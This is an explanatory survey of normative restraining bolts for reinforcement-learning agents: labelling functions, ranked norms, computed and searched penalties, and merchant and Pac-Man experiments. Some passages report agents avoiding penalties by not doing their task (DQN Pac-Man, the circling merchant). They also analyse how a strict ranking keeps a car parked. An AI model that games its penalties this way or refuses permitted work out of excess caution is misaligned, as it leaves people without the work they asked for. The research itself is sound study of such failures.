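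In all three cases, obeying the norms cost the merchant some profit, which makes these tests harder than the Rome group's, though they are still small. Neufeld and colleagues show one route for each set of norms and don't report how often repeated training runs produce the same result. They also set the penalties by trial and error.

### How much of the original separation survives

The original bolt observed the world through its own sensors, and De Giacomo and colleagues described its features and the agent's as "apparently unrelated". The Vienna group's bolt has no sensors of its own. Its labelling function L computes propositions such as *at_tree* or *sundown* from the agent's state s, and the automaton reads them together with the latest action a:

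q′ = δ(q, L(s) ∪ {a})

In 2025 the group made the labels depend on both state and action, and required the bolt and the agent's MDP to have the same labelling function. By 2026 they were describing the 2019 bolt as sharing its labelling function with the agent's MDP too, but De Giacomo and colleagues did not define it that way.

Like a reward machine, this kind of bolt can't enforce a rule about something that isn't evident from the agent's state and action. It also needs someone to write the labelling function, which amounts to the "glue" the Rome group wanted to avoid.

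The authority also has to know which actions the agent has. Neufeld and colleagues included actions because norms often forbid the act itself, whatever its result. A norm against "extract" works for this merchant, but not for another agent whose corresponding action is "swing axe". The 2019 bolts could cover some acts without this knowledge. In Sapientino, for example, the bolt detected the robot's beeps with its own sensor.

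The two sets of norms whose q never changes don't strictly need the bolt's formal machinery. Their penalties depend only on the merchant's state and action, so an engineer could write them into the merchant's ordinary reward function and get the same behaviour. The formulas still make it much easier to see which norm each penalty belongs to and to change one without affecting the others.

The agent and the bolt still use separate vocabularies, since the agent never has to evaluate a formula. In the group's 2026 experiments with the video game Pac-Man, some agents received images of the maze, while the bolt's formulas referred to events such as eating a blue ghost. Those agents had to learn which patterns of pixels led to penalties. But the bolt's labels now come from the same underlying state as the agent's image, so the authority has no independent view of the world.

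In exchange, the Vienna group gets a sounder theory. If s is Markovian and the labels are computed from s and a, then q, s and a determine the probabilities of the next pair (q′, s′). The Rome group's Theorem 6 is missing this condition, but the Vienna group's setup guarantees it, so the theorem's conclusion holds there.

Neufeld and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that a ready-made labelling function is a strong assumption for many real problems. They suggested that an object-detection program could supply the labels from images, but warned that its mistakes would lead to undeserved or missing penalties. Images from a ceiling camera would give the bolt information that the agent couldn't get, as in the 2019 arrangement, but images from the agent's own camera would not.

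The repair allows this. The host of the party could attach a penalty to ◇(minor ∧ alcohol), use the bolt's own camera to determine both facts, and reset the automaton after each violation. The robot would gain nothing by lingering, and the host could again write a rule about ages that the robot can't perceive. But the condition missing from Theorem 6 would no longer hold automatically.

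## Setting the penalties: ranked norms and larger environments

A normative restraining bolt needs a penalty for each norm, but the norm alone does not determine how large the penalty should be. For the merchant forbidden to cut wood, the right size depended on the price of wood, the length of the journey and the discount factor. Neufeld and colleagues therefore set their penalties by trial and error in 2024.

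A year later, Neufeld and colleagues listed the drawbacks of doing this. Tuning becomes unwieldy when norms conflict, any change in the norms requires retraining the agent, and there is no proof that the agent's best policy breaks the norms as rarely as possible. They proposed an *ordered normative restraining bolt*, in which the authority only ranks the norms and an algorithm computes the penalties from the ranking.

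### A separate value for each norm

The earlier bolt adds its penalties to the agent's own reward, so the agent learns from a single total. In the 2025 version, the agent receives a list of rewards at each step:

[−R₁, …, −R_N, R]

Here Rᵢ is 1 if the step violates norm i and 0 otherwise, and R is the agent's own reward. The penalties become weights on this list:

total = R − r₁R₁ − … − r_N R_N

The total is the same as before, but the agent now learns a separate Q-table for each norm and one for the task. For each action, a norm's table holds the discounted count of violations that will follow, stored as a negative number. To choose an action, the agent multiplies each norm's entry by that norm's penalty and adds the results to the task's entry.

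Suppose the merchant is at a tree, and its task table gives 120 for cutting wood and 60 for walking on. The table for the wood ban gives −1 for cutting and 0 for walking on. With a penalty of 80, cutting is worth 120 − 80 = 40, so the merchant walks on. With a penalty of 50, cutting is worth 70, so it cuts.

### Maximal compliance, and when it is possible

Let Vᵢ(s) be the value of state s counting only norm i, which is minus the expected discounted number of violations from then on. A policy π* is *maximally compliant* if, for every state s and every norm i,

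Vᵢ(s) under π* = the highest Vᵢ(s) under any policy

Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy minimises the discounted count of violations of every norm. The proof is short because maximising the negative of a count is the same as minimising the count.

Agata Ciabattoni and Emery Neufeld also wrote a plain-language account of the work, Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), which describes the ordered bolt as guaranteeing that an optimal agent violates norms as little as possible. The guarantee is slightly weaker than that because later violations are discounted. With γ = 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations seven steps later count as 2 × 0.9⁷ = 0.96. An agent that minimises the discounted count would therefore choose the two later violations. With γ = 0.99, it would do so only if they were at least 69 steps away.

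A maximally compliant policy may not exist. Neufeld and colleagues require that each state have at least one action that is best for every norm. An agent that always takes such an action is maximally compliant. The condition fails in a dilemma, where obeying one norm means violating another. For example, the merchant may have to reach the market by sunset and stay out of dangerous areas when every road to the market passes through one. At the edge of the dangerous area, no action is best for both norms, because the merchant must go in to meet the deadline and turn back to obey the ban.

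The condition is strict because it applies to every state, even those a sensible agent would never visit, so a single dilemma anywhere on the map violates it.

### Replacing the condition with a ranking

With a ranking, the authority decides in advance which norm gives way. A *prioritised compliance policy* is one that survives this selection:

1. Of all policies, keep those with the fewest discounted violations of the top norm.
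2. Of these, keep those with the fewest violations of the next norm.
3. Continue down the list.

This is a *lexicographic* order, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Some policy always remains, so the condition about dilemmas is no longer needed. The agent's own task ranks below all the norms.

Schiehl (2023), a thesis at TU Wien, had already applied a strict order to agents playing Pac-Man. Those agents used a learning algorithm for ranked objectives, which first minimises the penalties for violations and then optimises for the agent's other aims. The ordered bolt instead converts the ranking into fixed penalties, so ordinary Q-learning can enforce it.

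### Computing two penalties

An invented map shows how the conversion works. The merchant has four possible policies, and rewards are not discounted. The deadline norm has penalty r₁ and the ban on dangerous areas has penalty r₂.

| Policy | Deadlines missed | Dangerous areas entered | Own reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1 | 0 | 0 | −r₁ |
| Direct road | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 − r₂ |
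| Rich road | 0 | 2 | 150 | 150 − 2r₂ |
| Direct road with a detour for ore | 1 | 1 | 110 | 110 − r₁ − r₂ |

Suppose the authority ranks the deadline first. Only the direct road and the rich road meet it, and the direct road enters fewer dangerous areas, so the merchant should take the direct road. The penalties must make this policy's total higher than every other total, say by at least 1:

- better than staying at home: 100 − r₂ ≥ −r₁ + 1
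- better than the rich road: 100 − r₂ ≥ 150 − 2r₂ + 1, so r₂ ≥ 51
- better than the detour: 100 − r₂ ≥ 110 − r₁ − r₂ + 1, so r₁ ≥ 11

The smallest penalties that satisfy all three are r₁ = 11 and r₂ = 51. The direct road then earns 49, the rich road and the detour earn 48 each, and staying at home earns −11. Finding the smallest sum that satisfies such inequalities is a *linear programming* problem, which standard software can solve. The margin of 1 prevents ties. If r₂ were 50, the direct road and the rich road would both earn 50, and the merchant might learn either.

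The higher-ranked norm gets the smaller penalty here, because the merchant gains only 10 by being late but 50 by entering the second dangerous area. If the authority ranks the ban on danger first, the merchant should stay at home. This requires r₂ = 111, but r₁ can be almost zero.

A real map has too many policies to list by hand. With 5 actions and 20 states, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. Most can be ignored because no penalties would make them the best choice. For example, a policy that arrives late, enters two dangerous areas and earns 120 is always worse than the rich road. The *convex hull* is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights.

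*Convex hull value iteration*, which Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan published in 2008, computes this set. Ordinary value iteration calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, and repeats this until the values stop changing. Their version stores a set of value lists for each state instead of one number, and drops any list that would not be best under any choice of weights. Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had combined it with linear programming to find weights for hand-written ethical rewards. Neufeld and colleagues use the same combination but take their violation counts from the automata.

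They prove that any policy optimal under the computed penalties is a prioritised compliance policy. When every episode begins in the same state, they save time by imposing the inequalities only in that state. The proof then doesn't cover how the merchant behaves in places its best policy never reaches, such as a distant field where somebody might set it down.

### The cost of the computation

The computation can take a lot of time and memory, because in the worst case the hull contains every possible policy. Each norm's automaton also multiplies the number of states. Computing the penalties for the merchant's conflict between the deadline and the dangerous areas took about two and a half hours on a server and up to 256 GB of memory. The penalties for the other merchant experiments were easy to compute on a machine with 16 GB.

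Standard value iteration, at least, also needs the transition probabilities. The merchant still learns without a model of its world, but whoever computes the penalties must have one, which the original bolt did not require. The computation must also identify the right policy before it can find penalties that enforce it. An authority with a complete model could therefore give the merchant that policy directly, and training then mainly confirms that the penalties work. Computed penalties seem most useful when the authority has a model but can influence the agent only through its rewards.

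### The merchant with computed penalties

Neufeld and colleagues tested the ordered bolt on the merchant's larger map.

| Norms | Computed penalties | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market by sunset; stay out of dangerous areas | 15.5; 57.5 | crossed one dangerous area, avoided the next, arrived on time |
| Stay out of dangerous areas; if attacked there, unload | 2.9; 67.7 | unloaded in the area it had to cross, avoided the next |
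| Do not cut wood, with a permission that starts later | 88.1 | passed the first tree, cut the second, then stopped |

When the deadline was ranked above the ban, the merchant no longer circled near its home, even though the deadline's penalty is the smaller of the two, as on the invented map. It then avoided the second dangerous area, although the route through it had more resources.

The ban on dangerous areas has a penalty of 57.5 in one experiment and 2.9 in another. In the second experiment, the penalty for not unloading already helps to keep the merchant out, so the ban needs only a small penalty of its own. The simulation in that experiment also forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market. A penalty computed for one set of norms therefore can't simply be reused with another.

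In 2024 the group set the penalties by hand, at 5 for danger and 120 for failing to unload. Both are a little under twice the computed values. These higher penalties did no visible harm. The computed penalties are the smallest that work, so they leave less room for errors in the merchant's estimates. An authority that doubts how well the agent has learned could choose a larger margin.

### Changing the norms after training

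Because each norm has its own Q-table, the authority can switch one off without deleting what the agent has learned about it. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + f₁(t)·r₁·Q₁(s, a) + … + f_N(t)·r_N·Q_N(s, a)

where fᵢ(t) is 1 if norm i is in force at time t and 0 if it isn't. At the tree in the earlier example, switching off the wood ban leaves 120 for cutting against 60 for walking on, so the merchant cuts. Switching it back on restores the old choice. The authority may have to solve the linear program again for the remaining norms, but it can keep the convex hull, which is the expensive part.

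In the merchant experiment, the permission to cut wood while carrying none took effect only after 15 steps, so the merchant passed the first tree and cut the second.

This method doesn't always produce the best behaviour under the new norms, because the tables estimate what will follow if the merchant keeps behaving as it did under the old ones. Suppose it comes to a fork, with ore worth 50 on the left and trees worth 150 on the right. Under the ban it learned that the right-hand road earns nothing, since it never cut the trees there. When the authority lifts the ban, the tables still give 50 for left and 0 for right, so the merchant goes left. It would cut a tree it was standing next to, but it needs more training to go looking for one. The published experiment seems to have required only the easier kind of decision, like whether to cut an adjacent tree.

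The ranking also covers only written norms, and Tulcan observes that these may not cover every circumstance in which breaking one is right. The thesis therefore treats norms as arising from human values, and its *value-based* ordered bolt permits a violation when those values justify it. For example, a ban on crossing a solid line in the road protects people's safety, but crossing the line to avoid a fallen cyclist might also protect it. To use this bolt, the authority must also supply the values and their connection to each norm. Tulcan tests the ordered and value-based bolts on conflicting norms, conditional obligations and duties that arise from violations, and compares them with the two earlier bolts.

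### Why a strict ranking can keep a car in the garage

In 2026 Neufeld and colleagues, now with Thorsten Engesser and Martin Tappler, objected to the strict ranking. They consider a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. A strict ranking first discards every policy with more than the minimum number of collisions. Since any trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, only policies that leave the car parked remain, whether the risk of driving is one in ten or one in a billion.

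Computed penalties would enforce this. If a trip earns the car a reward of 10 and the risk of a collision is one in a million, the penalty has to exceed 10 million to outweigh that reward. The merchant didn't have this problem because it could reach the market by sunset and still have choices left for the lower-ranked aims.

Less extreme cases can occur between two norms. Under a strict ranking, a policy that violates the top norm very slightly less often than another ranks higher, even if it constantly breaks the second norm.

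Neufeld and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a score for the policy as a whole, which they call ζ (zeta):

ζ = average reward / highest possible reward + the sum over all norms of b^w(i) × compliance with norm i

Compliance with a norm is 1 if the agent never violates it and 0 if the agent violates it as often as possible. The rank w(i) is a whole number, higher for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. With b = 10, the task has weight 1, a norm of rank 1 has weight 10 and a norm of rank 2 has weight 100.

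Hanif Sherali and Allen Soyster showed in 1983 that if b is large enough, the policy with the highest ζ is the one a strict ranking would choose. Neufeld and colleagues use a smaller b so that a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm can outweigh a slight decline on a higher one.

The choice of b then determines how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the car gets a full task score of 1 for a trip and 0 for staying in the garage, and each trip has probability p of a collision. With b = 10 and one norm of rank 1, staying in the garage scores 10 and a trip scores 1 + 10(1 − p), so the car should drive whenever p is below 10%. That threshold is absurd for collisions, though it may be fine for a norm about courtesy. To keep the car at home when the risk exceeds one in a million, b has to be a million. The weaker ranking avoids the paralysis, but someone has to decide how many trips justify one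 collision.

Constrained policy optimisation, described two sections above, lets the authority state such a limit directly as an allowed average cost. A limit of one collision in a million trips is easier to explain than a value of b.

### Bolts for neural networks

The group tested the weaker ranking in the video game Pac-Man, which is far too large for convex hull value iteration. Pac-Man moves through a 5 × 18 maze with 55 food pellets. Each pellet is either eaten or still there, which alone allows 2⁵⁵ (about 36 quadrillion) combinations. That is too many situations to list in a table of values, so the agents use neural networks.

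Two learning methods replace the table. A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, estimates Q(s, a) with a neural network, so experience in one situation also affects the estimates for similar ones. It stores recent steps and learns from random samples of them. *Proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, trains a network that gives a probability for each action. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update.

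The bolt works with both methods because it only changes the reward and adds inputs. One version of the agent receives 83 numbers that describe the game, such as the positions of the ghosts and the nearest food. The bolt adds one input for each automaton state, set to 1 when the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise.

Standard software for deep reinforcement learning takes a single reward, so Neufeld and colleagues went back to adding the penalties to the agent's own reward. The agent therefore has no separate values for each norm, and the authority can't switch a norm off without further training.

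### Searching for penalties

The researchers couldn't compute the penalties, so they used a program to search for them. For each set of norms, it tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, using earlier results to choose promising ones. It trained five agents with each combination, let each agent play 1,000 games and calculated ζ with b = 10.

Training a single agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core. For a set of norms that needs this much training, the full search would take about 2,500 core-hours.

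As the penalty for eating ghosts rose, violations and the game score both fell, then levelled off. The search produced a penalty of 1,637. When two norms conflicted, a very high penalty for violating one led to more violations of the other.

For this particular ζ, the ideal penalties also follow from simple algebra. Leaving out discounting, ζ is a weighted sum of the average score and the average numbers of violations. Maximising it is therefore the same as maximising the score minus a fixed amount for each violation:

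penalty for norm i = highest possible score × b^w(i) / highest possible number of violations

For the ban on eating ghosts, this gives 1,795 × 10 / 4, or about 4,488. A perfect learner would need no search, but real networks are imperfect and may learn better from smaller penalties. For a norm of rank 2 that the agent can break once per game, the formula gives 179,500, a hundred times the highest possible score, which could easily drown out everything else the agent has to learn. The authority would also need a search if it wanted a score that isn't a weighted sum.

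As a check, the group returned to the merchant and searched for penalties there too. The search doesn't look for the smallest penalties, so it found different ones from those of 2025, but the merchant learned the same policy.

### What the computed and sampled penalties guarantee

The 2025 method comes with a proof that, if the model is right and the agent learns an optimal policy, no other policy has a lower discounted count of violations of the top norm. The same holds for each lower norm among the policies that tie on every norm above it.

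No such proof exists for the 2026 penalties. The search picks the best of 100 combinations using a noisy measurement, and a neural network may not find the best policy for the penalties it receives. Neufeld and colleagues measured how often the trained agents broke the norms. For each result, they trained 20 new agents and had each play 10,000 games, a much more thorough test than in the earlier merchant experiments.

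In their results, the search seems to have missed better penalties for one set of two norms. The penalties it selected led to 0.17 and 0.21 violations per game with DQN, while an alternative set led to 0.08 and 0.05, with a slightly lower score.

### Pac-Man under six sets of norms

Pac-Man earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses 1 point per step. Two ghosts wander at random. If one catches Pac-Man, the game ends with a loss of 500 points. Each of the two power pellets makes the ghosts harmless for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The maximum score is 1,795, which matches 550 for the pellets, 500 for winning and 800 for eating ghosts four times, minus 55 for the steps taken.

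The researchers combined four norms:

- *Vegan*: do not eat ghosts.
- *Blue permission*: an exception to the vegan norm that allows Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost. The two together make Pac-Man "vegetarian".
- *Hungry*: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- *Penalty*: after eating a ghost, stop for one turn.

For each set of norms, the table shows the results for the learning method that the researchers used in the search. The baseline figures show how often agents without a bolt violated each norm.

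| Norms | Method | Violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | vegan 3.71; vegetarian 1.85; hungry 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | vegan 3.64; vegetarian 1.82; hungry 0.73 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | hungry 0.036; vegan 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
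| Hungry and vegetarian | DQN | hungry 0.17; vegetarian 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | PPO | hungry 0.033; vegan 1.10; penalty 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

The vegan agent ate a ghost about once in 112 games, whereas the baseline ate nearly four per game. The vegan agent scored much lower, mostly because the norm puts 800 points out of reach. It earned 87% of 995, the highest score possible without eating ghosts, while the baseline earned 83% of its own maximum. The vegan agent also won more often, perhaps because it didn't chase ghosts that might become dangerous.

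The hungry and vegan norms conflict because the first requires Pac-Man to eat one ghost and the second requires him to eat none. With the hungry norm ranked higher, the ideal result is 0 hungry violations and 1 vegan violation per game. The PPO agent came close, eating more than one ghost in only 5.6% of games.

DQN failed badly on the same pair of norms. It won 18% of its games and scored 44 points on average, violating the hungry norm in 41% of games and the vegan norm 0.09 times per game. In about half its games it neither ate a ghost nor broke the hungry norm, which means it never reached 100 points in those games. Whether it lost early or held back, it avoided both penalties by not doing its task, much as the merchant did by circling near its home.

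The researchers had tuned these penalties for PPO, which may explain the failure. When they added the third norm and searched for new penalties, again with PPO, the DQN agents won 77% of their games.

If the hungry norm had strict priority, Pac-Man could also end up like the car in the garage. An agent that never scores 100 points can't violate the norm, while one that plays properly always risks failing to catch a ghost in time, so the safest policy would be to stay below 100 points.

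For the hungry and vegetarian norms, the researchers calculated which of the penalties they had tried was best for different values of b. Raising b, which brings the metric closer to a strict ranking, only slightly reduced violations of the hungry norm but greatly increased violations of the vegetarian norm. This directly supports their objection, though it comes from one set of norms in one game.

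### Learning from images

Some DQN agents received pictures of the maze instead of the 83 numbers. They learned to follow the vegan norm almost perfectly, averaging 0.0009 violations per game, and won 88% of their games. For the vegetarian norm, they averaged 0.10 violations per game, about twice as many as the agents that received numbers.

Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the ghosts' colours, which turn very pale orange and very pale blue when Pac-Man can eat them. The software also converted each picture to greyscale, so the agent had to learn a norm about colour from differences in brightness. PPO had a similar difficulty even with numerical inputs. It used the permission to eat the blue ghost 0.73 times per game, compared with 1.9 for DQN, probably because its inputs made the ghosts hard to tell apart. Although the bolt's formula was the same in every case, the result depended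 on what the agent could distinguish.

Image-based agents also learned the hungry norm when it was the only norm, with 0.14 violations per game, but they won only 65% of their games. In the best trial, they had 0.07 violations per game and won 86%. Training failed for the remaining sets of norms. The vegan penalty arrives as soon as the agent eats a ghost, but the penalty for not eating one arrives only when the score reaches 100, so the agent has trouble connecting it to its cause. The researchers suggest giving part of the penalty earlier, as reward shaping does, but expect existing methods would need adapting for norms.

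### Comparison with methods that plan around the norms

Two other methods had already taught Pac-Man the vegan and vegetarian norms. *Policy fixes* uses a logic-based planner to find the smallest change that makes a policy comply. OFTEN-DEEPRL builds such fixes into a neural network's training. Neufeld and colleagues compare violations and scores per game.

| Method | Vegan: violations | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations | Vegetarian: score |
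|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt with PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| Bolt with DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

The bolts do clearly better on the vegan norm. On the vegetarian norm, the comparison with OFTEN-DEEPRL is mixed: DQN scores higher but commits more violations, while PPO commits slightly fewer violations but scores much lower.

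The figures for the other two methods come from their published results, and the bolts were trained on more experience. Both planning methods need an abstract model of the game and handle only maintenance obligations, so the comparison leaves out the hungry and penalty norms. Their training steps are also considerably slower because the planner has to run.
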